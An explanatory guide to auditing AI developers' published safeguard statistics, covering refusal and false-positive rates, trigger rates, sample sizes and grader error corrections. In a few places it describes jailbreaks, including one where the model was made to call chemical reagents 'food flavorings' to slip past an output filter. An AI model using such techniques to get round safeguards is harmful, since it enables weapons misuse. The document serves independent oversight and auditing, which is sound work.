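# How outsiders can check AI developers' statistics about their own safeguards

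## What developers report about their safeguards and who can check it

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use safeguards to stop their models from giving harmful help, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also publish statistics about these safeguards, typically the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks by mistake, the share of all use in which the filter acts, or how much effort testers spent trying to defeat it. Governments, businesses and ordinary users rely on these figures to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and usable enough to pay for. Most of the figures come from traffic logs and internal tests that only the developer can see.

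### The layers around a current model

Developers use several safeguards together, hoping that an attack that gets past one will fail at the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fairly typical set. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI first trains the model itself to decline disallowed requests, including ones disguised to look innocent.

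Classifiers are automated filters that run alongside the model. They score a request or an answer and trigger when the score passes a threshold. One kind reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. If their pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system holds back the text until a second check clears or blocks it. Another classifier quickly scans every conversation for biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics and passes whatever it flags to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the answer falls into a forbidden category.

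OpenAI also monitors accounts over time. For example, if a user keeps pushing towards exploit development, OpenAI may apply stricter filters, remove access to some capabilities, or in the worst cases suspend or ban the account. Vetted researchers can apply for "trusted access", which has looser filters for their field.

Anthropic similarly lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring (looking for misuse after the fact) alongside its classifiers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such monitor. After each response, the system adds a short instruction for the model to judge whether the conversation involved a harmful request and how urgently a human should look at it.

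### What a user sees when a safeguard triggers

If the model itself refuses, it replies that it won't help. When a classifier flags a request, the result varies. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a less capable model answers flagged cybersecurity requests under a visible label, which is called a fallback. An attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning is blocked outright. If the user has turned off automatic fallback, the conversation pauses. Software developers who use the model through its programming interface (API) get a stop code unless they have set up a fallback themselves. The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they may react to words the user never typed.

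OpenAI tells users of its API and its coding tool Codex to expect either a delay for extra checks or the message "This content can't be shown". After a series of risky-looking requests, the extra checks can temporarily apply to everything the account sends. A notice does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

Some safeguards act without the user's knowledge. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the safeguards against requests about building frontier language models acted without any notice. Users objected, and the company reversed its decision. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Anthropic explained that it had originally reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one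 could be narrower and ship quickly "with very few false positives". Users could not have checked the claim about false positives because they could not see when the safeguard acted.

### Four outcomes and what they add up to

The table counts exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer. An exchange is either harmful or harmless, and the safeguard either triggers or does not. The table shows the four combinations for 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, with a filter that detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. The 0.05% is the refusal rate on harmless queries that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports; the other inputs are invented for illustration.

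| | Harmful exchange (100) | Harmless exchange (999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard triggers | True positive: 95 | False positive: about 500 |
| Safeguard does not trigger | False negative: 5 | True negative: about 999,400 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the safeguard blocks or flags, here 500 out of 999,900. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses, here 5 out of 100. The trigger rate is the share of all traffic it blocks or flags, here 595 out of 1,000,000, or about 0.06%.

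Of those 595 flags, only 95 are right. That is about 16%, from a filter that bothers just one harmless exchange in 2,000. The reason is that harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by roughly 10,000 to one, so a tiny fraction of the first group still swamps nearly all of the second. In general, if $p$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

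$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

Catching more of the harmful exchanges would barely make the filter's flags more accurate. Even if it caught all 100, only about 17% of its flags would be right. The amount of misuse matters far more. If 1% of exchanges were harmful, about 95% of the same filter's flags would be right, and if about one in 1,900 were harmful, half would be. Working out what share of flags are mistakes therefore requires an estimate of how common misuse is as well as the false-positive rate, and outsiders do not have that estimate.

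The trigger rate is also a poor measure of how many harmful exchanges a filter catches. A filter that missed all of them but produced the same false positives would trigger 500 times instead of 595, so the two filters would look almost the same to outsiders.

The filter in the example may still be a good one. How much its 500 mistakes matter depends on what follows a flag. Suspending 500 innocent users would be serious, while a second look would barely affect them. This is why Anthropic's newer classifiers work in two stages. The first screen uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them, so it can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm.

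The table also assumes that somebody knows which exchanges are harmful, but developers partly choose where to draw that line. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that it believes are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. These are intentional false positives. Dual-use work, which can serve good or bad ends, is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and professional virology is inside the scope. By that definition, the classifier makes no error when the system hands a vaccine researcher's harmless question to a weaker model, even though the researcher loses the better answer.

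### Jailbreaks

Some false negatives are accidental, but attackers cause others deliberately with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests that get past the safeguards. In one jailbreak that Anthropic's testers found, the attacker had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that its answer looked harmless to a filter that checked only the answer.

A miss rate measured on ordinary harmful requests is a poor guide to how well a filter stops attackers who keep trying. If a filter misses 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries twenty times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn and the developer may ban them partway through. Still, the calculation shows why a 95% detection rate is weaker protection than it sounds, and why developers watch accounts as well as single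 requests.

Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers fear these most because a serious attack usually needs help with many steps, and a universal method means the attacker doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each one. Tests differ in how many requests a method must unlock to count as universal.

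### Where the figures appear

System cards contain the most numbers. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a false-positive claim, that the model did not over-refuse on 97.8% of benign biology prompts, and a jailbreak-resistance claim, that it refused 98.2% of attacks in a fixed set aimed at severe biological harm. Launch posts tend to give a few headline figures for general readers, such as Anthropic's trigger-rate claim that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Research papers and technical posts report results for a particular method, such as the 0.05% figure above. Anthropic also discusses its safeguards in risk reports, which assess the dangers of a developer's models as a whole.

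### Why an outsider should check

An honest developer can still publish a misleading figure, partly because it chooses the test. In OpenAI's own biology evaluation, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran its own test, BioTIER, on a version of Astra with safeguards in place. That version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. (SecureBio had used the same test on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a mix of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts.) The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the prompts and scoring differ and OpenAI tested the model alone. But someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would get a more favourable impression of Astra than someone who saw only SecureBio's, and readers could not have compared the two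 without the outside test.

The developer also holds the data. Measuring a false-positive rate on real traffic requires a sample of real conversations and a grader, the person or model that decides which blocks were wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that their monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a 1% false-positive rate. Anthropic built the monitor, runs the stronger classifier, and keeps the conversations. Developers have decent reasons for secrecy, including users' privacy. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of its card as a public summary of a longer internal report, which it withholds in part because the details could help attackers. But outsiders cannot tell whether a developer left something out for such reasons or because the omission suited it.

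Developers also make simple mistakes. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, after finding on its own that it had misconfigured the original runs.

Finally, developers benefit from reporting good results. A low false-positive rate attracts customers and strong resistance to jailbreaks reassures governments, and people generally look harder for errors in disappointing results than in pleasing ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies "grading their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. It proposes that independent auditors review the confidential material and publish their conclusions. It argues that publishing more would not fix the problem, since many of the relevant details should stay confidential and take an expert to interpret.

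### Who needs what from a figure

Users mostly want to know how often safeguards will interfere with their own work, and an overall average can hide this. At launch, Fable 5 had a low overall trigger rate but blocked nearly all biology queries, so the average was no use to biologists.

Business customers need the rate for the exact model version, filters, thresholds and account type they are paying for. The rate can directly affect what they pay. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers for biology, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) and frontier model development stop before any answer appears. It justifies this partly by saying that its false-positive rates are lowest in those categories, but the help page with this policy doesn't include the rates.

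Governments care more about the failures. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is. Knowing that someone got past the filter is nearly useless to a government deciding whether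 to act unless it also knows what the method unlocks, how widely it works, and how hard it is to find and use.

Investors and insurers can see the same episode as a business risk, because a single reported bypass kept a flagship product off the market for nearly three weeks. A figure is useful to them if it helps predict the next such failure and its cost.

### Levels of access

How far anyone can test these figures depends on what the developer lets them see.

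- A member of the public with an ordinary account can send requests and record what comes back.
- An invited tester gets extra access, such as feedback on which layer blocked a request.
- An on-site auditor can inspect logs, internal records and staff testimony under a confidentiality agreement.
- A government body can test models and safeguards before release, and may have the power to act on the results.

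Invited testers and governments already test developers' safeguards. Anthropic reports that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Deep audits are much rarer. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest level, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Of the four kinds of checker, only members of the public need no special arrangement with the developer.

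## Turning a published figure into a claim that can be tested

The first part of a check is to turn a headline figure into a claim specific enough to be proven wrong. Anyone can do this, because it needs only the developer's published documents. "Our filter blocks 0.4% of harmless use" is too vague, since it could refer to requests or people, last month or last year, all users or only chemists. The missing details are often in an appendix, and occasionally they don't match the headline.

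### Questions to ask about a figure

- What event did the developer count: a first-stage flag, a block, a refusal, a fallback?
- Out of what total?
- Is one case a request, an answer, a session or a user?
- Whose traffic was it, and from which products?
- Which dates does it cover?
- Which configuration was running, meaning the model version, filters and account type?
- Where did the developer set the threshold, and how did it choose?
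- Who or what was the grader?
- Is the figure a rate or a change in a rate, and if it's a change, from what starting point?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage filter. The first stage flags about 5.5% of traffic for a closer look, while the system as a whole refuses 0.05%. A developer could honestly call either number its flag rate, even though the first is 110 times the second.

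An attack success rate should also be compared with the rate at which the same attacks succeed without safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) replayed a sample of attacks against an early filter and found that 0.5% succeeded. A model with no safety training and no filter gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only about 16% of the same attacks, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filter. The safeguards therefore cut the success rate by a factor of about 30, which is good but much less than the factor of 200 we would get by assuming that every attack succeeds without them.

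Results also depend heavily on whose traffic is measured, so a figure from ordinary conversations can mislead a professional chemist. A later filter from the same paper, aimed at chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in ordinary conversations. It wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

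The researchers chose the filter thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under limits fixed in advance. One limit was a 0.5-percentage-point increase in refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A developer can reach almost any false-positive rate this way, so a low rate means little unless the reader also knows how many attacks get through at the same setting.

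The 78% that Zhang and colleagues report for their monitor measures agreement with a stronger Anthropic classifier, and both systems could miss the same attack. The researchers also report that their monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. If the stronger classifier also supplied the labels for the monitor's 1% false-positive rate, some of those discoveries would count as false positives.

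Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons filter on 1,000 chemistry-related WildChat conversations. The model alone refused 3.6%, and the filter blocked another 3.4%. One could accurately report this result as a refusal rate of 7%, an increase of 3.4 percentage points, or 94% more refusals.

A relative change with no starting point is the least useful of these. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85% in its testing. That could be a fall from 20% of biology questions to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. The figure also includes correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, so it isn't a direct measure of the fall in false positives. Because the classifier changed, any earlier figure for biology on Fable 5 is now out of date.

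### Where the 0.38% and the 0.05% come from

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good case to practise on because the company has published so much about them. They are filters trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content (the "constitution"). Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the first paper, reported a 0.38% increase in refusals. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues described the same number as "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic" and reported 0.05% for their new system. When Anthropic announced that system, it restated this result as a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries and an 87% drop.

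Someone might quote any of seven figures in the two papers as the false-positive rate of Constitutional Classifiers. The first three rows come from Sharma and colleagues and the rest from Cunningham and colleagues. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Figure | System | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| About 44% | 2025 prototype, CBRN | Claude.ai traffic refused |
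| 1.74% | 2025 improved version, CBRN | False positives on Claude.ai traffic |
| 0.38 points | 2025 improved version, chemical weapons only | Extra refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| 0.073% | Previous generation as rebuilt for the 2026 paper, CBRN | Production queries refused |
| 0.038% | Single filter that reads request and answer together, CBRN | Production queries refused |
| 0.036% | Two-stage version of that filter, CBRN | Production queries refused |
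| 0.050% | Final 2026 system, CBRN | Production queries refused |

The 0.38% figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and Pro users, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals. Anthropic said in its announcement that the increase wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't mean there was no increase. The researchers computed separate error bars for the refusal rates with and without the filter, which makes a small difference hard to detect. But a filter on top of a model can only add refusals. If both versions handled the same conversations and the underlying model gave the same answers, the filter caused all 19, and the plausible range for the increase is roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

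The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new system normally scores real traffic without acting on it, so "refused" presumably means "would have been refused". Cunningham and colleagues give no sample size or confidence interval for the figure. A month of traffic to a popular model probably contains many millions of exchanges, which would make random error negligible. The dates are unclear, however, because a caption in the appendix attributes the refusal rates to the first week after deployment.

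A bigger issue is that the 0.05% is a trigger rate, meaning the share of all traffic that was flagged, whether harmful or harmless. The paper reports no check of which flags were wrong. Anthropic therefore relabelled the figure by describing it as "on harmless queries", although the change is fairly innocent. The wrong flags are only part of all flags, so if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05% and may be lower.

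The 87% drop is harder to defend. The old figure is for conversations on Claude.ai, and the new one is for queries to a different model. Some of the other differences raise the new system's rate, since it covers more topics and counts requests that the model would have refused anyway, which the 0.38% leaves out. But the 2026 paper contains a much closer comparison, the previous generation's rate of 0.073%, and the drop from that to 0.050% is about 32%. Most of the progress was not in the refusal rate, and two of the intermediate versions refused even less than the final one. Anthropic had sensible reasons to prefer the final system, which needs about an eighth of the computing power of the two-stage version and did best against attackers.

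The same numbers help to interpret a vaguer claim. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it said that it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers and twofold since releasing Claude Opus 4 that May, but it gave no rates. A tenth of 0.38% is 0.038%, which matches the single filter in the table, and 0.073% is about twice that, so Anthropic probably based its claim on these figures. If so, the twofold comparison is reasonable, but the tenfold one has the same problem as the 87% figure. The final 2026 system would also flag about a third more traffic than the system described at the launch.

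### One configuration at a time

An outsider should consider a filter's jailbreak rate and false positive rate together only if both come from the same model, filters and thresholds. Either rate is easy to lower alone, since blocking everything prevents all jailbreaks and blocking nothing avoids all false positives.

The 2025 results fail this test. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks by paid testers also refused 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and Anthropic acknowledged that it might not be practical to deploy. The improved CBRN version refused 1.74%, but the researchers tested its robustness with attacks that the earlier programme's testers had aimed at the prototype. Those attacks weren't designed to exploit the new version's weaknesses, as a real attacker's would be, and the researchers warn that the results may not be fully representative.

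The version with the 0.38% figure covered only chemical weapons, and its robustness figure is the share of automated attacks it blocked, 95%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a chemical-weapons version for a week, one entrant found a universal jailbreak. The paper and the announcement both distinguish the prototype from the later version, but a reader who skims either one could easily conclude that a single system withstood 3,000 hours of attacks and inconvenienced almost no users.

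Later documents make it clearer which system each result describes. Anthropic requires ASL-3 safeguards for models that might help people make such weapons. Its report on those safeguards lists the large-scale attacks on "Earlier Classifier Versions" separately from tests of the pre-release classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report both a refusal rate and the results of human attacks for the same final system.

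Smaller differences in configuration can also matter. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it published a graph in which the model made no progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. For that test, the company ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests, whereas in normal use a weaker model, then Claude Opus 4.8, would answer them. The result is evidence about Fable 5's classifiers. To measure how much help an attacker could get from the product, a tester would also have to count the help Opus 4.8 provides.

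### From requests to sessions

Some developers report rates per request and others per session, and the two can look wildly different for the same filter. Let $t$ be the trigger rate per request and $m$ the number of requests in a session. If each request triggers independently of the others, then

$$\text{share of sessions with at least one trigger} = 1-(1-t)^m$$

If a safeguard triggers on a fraction $t$ of requests, the chance that a session of $m$ requests contains at least one trigger is $1-(1-t)^m$. At a rate of 0.5% per request, about 4.9% of ten-request sessions contain a trigger.

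A rate per session can also be converted to a rate per request. Fable 5's launch figure of less than 5% of sessions means less than about 0.5% of requests if a session has ten requests, and less than about 0.1% if it has fifty. Without the typical session length, nobody can compare this figure with a rate per request.

The formula gives another reason to doubt the 87% drop, because in principle the whole drop could come from the change of unit. A filter that flags 0.05% of queries would flag about 0.38% of conversations if each conversation had seven or eight queries. The comparison with 0.073% avoids this problem because both rates are per query.

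Real triggers are not independent. Classifiers often read the whole conversation, so a word that triggers one may trigger it again on the next request, and some people's work is full of such words. Suppose 99 out of 100 users never trigger the filter, and the hundredth is a virologist who triggers it on half of their requests. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the average is still 0.5% per request. But only about 1% of ten-request sessions contain a trigger, instead of the 4.9% expected if triggers were independent, and nearly all of the virologist's sessions contain one.

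If every session has $m$ requests, the share of sessions affected lies between $t$, when triggers fill entire sessions, and $mt$, when no session has more than one. Here that is between 0.5% and 5%. The independence formula gives a result near the top of that range, so it tends to overstate how many sessions are affected and understate how many triggers each affected session has. If a developer published its per-request and per-session trigger rates and the typical session length, outsiders could work out how clustered its triggers are.

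Fable 5's original safeguard against requests about building frontier language models, which acted without notice, probably affected a small group of customers heavily. According to Data Science Dojo, a training company, Anthropic estimated that it affected around 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in under 0.1% of organisations. If all of the affected traffic came from those organisations, and they used the model as much as the average customer, the safeguard interfered with at least 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the figure would be at least 3%, still far above 0.03%.

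### Checking whether the figures fit together

A filter's triggers consist of harmful exchanges it caught and harmless ones it flagged by mistake. With $p$, $d$ and $f$ again standing for the harmful share, the detection rate and the false-positive rate, the trigger rate has to be

$$t = dp + f(1-p)$$

An outsider who knows any three of these can calculate the fourth, and two are often enough to set a limit. Solving for the harmful share gives

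$$p = \frac{t-f}{d-f}$$

Suppose a developer reports a trigger rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Even if the filter catches every harmful exchange ($d=1$), at least 0.95% of exchanges must be harmful, or about one in 105. If it catches only half of them, the share is 1.9%. Either share would be far more misuse than one would expect on a general-purpose chatbot if the filter targets only weapons of mass destruction.

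More likely, the two figures use different definitions. The trigger rate might count first-stage flags or whole sessions. The developer might have measured false positives on easy harmless prompts instead of real traffic. Or it might count more triggers as correct than the reader would, as with Anthropic's biology classifier and legitimate virology questions. In that case, $p$ is the share of traffic on restricted topics, and 0.95% isn't alarming.

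A trigger rate below the false-positive rate is also a warning sign. If both rates describe the same traffic and the filter flags harmful exchanges more often than harmless ones, the trigger rate can't be lower. This rule doesn't apply to the chemical-weapons filter's figures because they describe different traffic. The filter added 0.38 percentage points of refusals in ordinary conversations and wrongly blocked 26% of GPQA chemistry questions, but few people ask Claude graduate-level chemistry questions.

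The same check can be applied to the 0.05% figure. Cunningham and colleagues use it as a trigger rate, while Anthropic's announcement uses it as a false-positive rate. Both labels can be right only if the correct flags are too few to show after rounding, which means that at most about one exchange in 18,000 is both harmful and caught. That's quite believable for CBRN weapons. But figures that pass the check can still all be wrong, for example if the developer undercounts its triggers and its mistakes by the same proportion.

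### How the claim could have been stated

The dates, the model, the 0.05% figure and the hours of testing in the statement below come from the published documents. Anthropic could fill in most of the blanks from its own records, though it would need someone to grade a sample of the flags. If it considers its traffic volume commercially sensitive, a rounded count would be enough.

> From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, version [name] of the filter scored [number] exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on [products and account types] without acting on them. At the threshold now in use, it would have blocked [number] of them, or 0.05% (95% interval: [range]). These blocks would have affected [share] of sessions. [Grader] reviewed a random sample of [number] of the blocks and judged [number] to be wrong under [published rule]. The previous filter would have blocked [share] of the same exchanges.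 Testers attacked this version at this threshold for about 1,700 hours, with [result].

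## How many cases a check needs and how grading errors distort it

The reliability of the 0.05% in that statement depends on the sample sizes and intervals left blank. Safeguard figures mostly describe rare events, so even a large sample may contain hardly any of them. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, a tester who sends 1,000 will see no blocks about 61% of the time. With a filter that wrongly blocks four times as many, the tester would still see none about 14% of the time.

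### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a tester sends $n$ harmless requests and the filter blocks none. If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of that result is $(1-f)^n$. The tester can rule out any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound:

$$f_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To support a claim of 0.05%, a tester therefore needs about 3/0.0005 = 6,000 harmless requests with no blocks.

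*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) recommends this bound for small medical trials, where a few patients without side effects can make a treatment look harmless. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance also recommends the rule of three over counts of spontaneous reports for estimating how common a side effect is. Complaints from blocked users have a similar weakness to spontaneous reports, because nobody knows how many blocked users never complain.

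Most published tests are far too small to measure rates this low. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten public filters on 1,445 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points for accuracies near 50%. That is precise enough to rank filters whose accuracy ranges from 38% to 85%. But only 510 of the prompts were harmless, so even a filter that blocked none of them could have a false-positive rate of up to 0.59%, nearly twelve times 0.05%.

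If the filter does block something, the tester can use an exact binomial interval. With $x$ wrong blocks in $n$ requests, the upper bound is the rate $f$ at which $x$ or fewer blocks would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}f^i(1-f)^{n-i}=0.05$$

Any statistics package solves this. For rare events the answer is close to a fixed number divided by $n$.

| Wrong blocks found | Upper bound on the rate | Requests needed to support 0.05% |
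|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 12,600 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 21,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 33,900 |

A true claim can easily fail this test. If the true rate is exactly 0.05%, there is only a 5% chance that 6,000 requests produce no blocks. Even if it is 0.01%, the chance is 55%. So failing the test isn't evidence that the developer got the claim wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their filters by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, or roughly 19 and 5 per million. The two-sided 95% intervals are 10 to 32 per million and 0.1 to 28 per million. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance of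 finding at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the final system. The final system may well be better, but these counts are weak evidence that it is.

### Telling 0.05% from 0.1%

A sceptic usually wants to know whether the true rate is noticeably worse than the published one. Let $f_0$ be the published rate and $f_1$ the worse rate that the sceptic wants to detect. The usual approximate formula for the number of cases is

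$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{f_0(1-f_0)}+0.842\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)}}{f_1-f_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly accusing an accurate developer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a rate as bad as $f_1$. If the developer claims a rate of 0.05% and $f_1$ is 0.1%, the top of the fraction is 0.0634 and the bottom is 0.0005, so $n$ is about 16,000.

The formula is slightly optimistic for events this rare. An exact calculation gives about 18,000 requests, with the tester rejecting the claim at 15 or more wrong blocks. An accurate developer would average nine and the worse one eighteen. (Bank supervisors use a similar cut-off when they count the days on which a bank lost more than its model predicted.)

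Large errors take far fewer requests to catch. If the true rate is 0.5% instead of the claimed 0.05%, 600 requests are enough, and the tester can reject the claim at two wrong blocks. A small outside test can therefore expose a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten, but it provides little evidence about one that is wrong by a factor of two.

### Repeated requests from one user

All these numbers assume independent cases, so twenty requests from the same chemist count for less than twenty from different people. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. If each user contributes $m$ requests, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user, then

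$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

The effective sample size is the number of requests divided by the design effect. In the earlier example, one user in a hundred is a virologist who triggers the filter on half of their requests, so $\rho$ is about 0.5. A sample of 6,000 requests from 300 such users, twenty each, then has a design effect of 10.5 and an effective sample size of only about 570. If none of the 6,000 requests triggered the filter, the upper bound on the trigger rate would be roughly 0.5%, ten times what the rule of three gives for 6,000 independent requests.

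A clean sample can't be used to estimate $\rho$, because it has no failures to correlate. The tester has to take a value from other data or avoid the problem by sampling one request from each of many users. Attempts in attack tests are clustered too. In the comparison above, a few testers who kept refining the same ideas produced many of the attempts, so the correct intervals are probably wider than the ones given.

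### When the grader makes mistakes

Someone also has to decide which cases count. Developers and researchers increasingly leave this to another language model, because people are slow and expensive. Even a grader that is right 99.9% of the time is often not accurate enough when the events being counted are rare.

Suppose 500 of a million exchanges are harmful, a rate of 0.05%. A grader recognises 90% of them and wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful. It reports 450 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, for a measured rate of 0.145%. That is nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the reported cases are mistakes.

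*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a model grades a daily sample of posts. The team notes that missed violations can lower the measured rate only by a limited proportion, while posts wrongly marked as violations can inflate it many times over. It therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect until staff have re-examined the posts behind it.

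If the grader's error rates are known, simple algebra removes the bias. Let $q$ be the share of cases that the grader calls harmful, $s$ the share of harmful cases it recognises and $e$ the share of harmless cases it gets wrong. With $p$ again the true harmful share, $q = sp + e(1-p)$, and so

$$p=\frac{q-e}{s-e}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The same formula earlier gave the harmful share from a trigger rate, but here the grader takes the place of the filter. In the example, (0.00145 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) gives back 0.05%.

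But the corrected rate depends heavily on $e$. An auditor who estimated $e$ at 0.12% instead of 0.1% would get 0.028%, and one who estimated it at 0.08% would get 0.072%. To estimate the corrected rate to within 0.02 percentage points, the auditor would need people to check the grader on about 119,000 harmless exchanges. Without using a model to grade, people could reach the same precision by grading about 48,000 randomly sampled exchanges themselves.

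*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows when the correction is worth using. Its intervals combine the uncertainty from the graded cases with the uncertainty from the human-checked ones. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while uncorrected intervals almost never did. But the correction helps most when the true rate is near 50%. If a grader is equally accurate on both kinds of case, the paper's condition implies that for a rate of 0.05%, the grader must err less than about 0.05% of the time for the correction to beat human grading with the same number of labels. None of the seven model graders tested was accurate enough even on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, which is a much easier statistical problem.

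The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the human-checked cases as on the real ones. Lee and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the two sets can contain different shares of harmful cases, so an auditor can deliberately collect extra harmful examples for human checking. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses the same correction and its sampling error.

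A grader's error rates often vary with what it is grading. A grader checked on recipes and obvious weapons requests will look more accurate than it is on ordinary microbiology. To avoid this problem, Pinterest's team draws the human-checked posts in the same way as the main sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against estimating a grader's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions from a standard exam benchmark, this shortcut produced a confident but wrong ranking of two models. Someone comparing a developer's new safeguard with its old one could make the same mistake and report an improvement that came from a change in the grader's error rates.

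An auditor who knows only roughly how accurate the grader is can still give a range for the true failure rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a method for estimating failure rates from limits on the grader's errors. In the example above, if the auditor knows only that $e$ is between 0 and 0.2%, then a measured rate of 0.145% means the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.16%, even before accounting for sampling error.

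These problems are small when the grader reviews only blocked exchanges. If a filter blocks 500 exchanges in a million and a reviewer misjudges 10% of those blocks, the count of wrong blocks is off by at most 50, which changes the false-positive rate by at most 0.005 percentage points. All the false positives are among those 500 blocked exchanges, so anyone with access to them can estimate the number of false positives with fairly little work.

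### Harm that nobody flagged

Developers mostly review the cases their systems flagged, since the misuse they know about is there. They can't find missed harm this way, because it is scattered among the cases the systems didn't flag.

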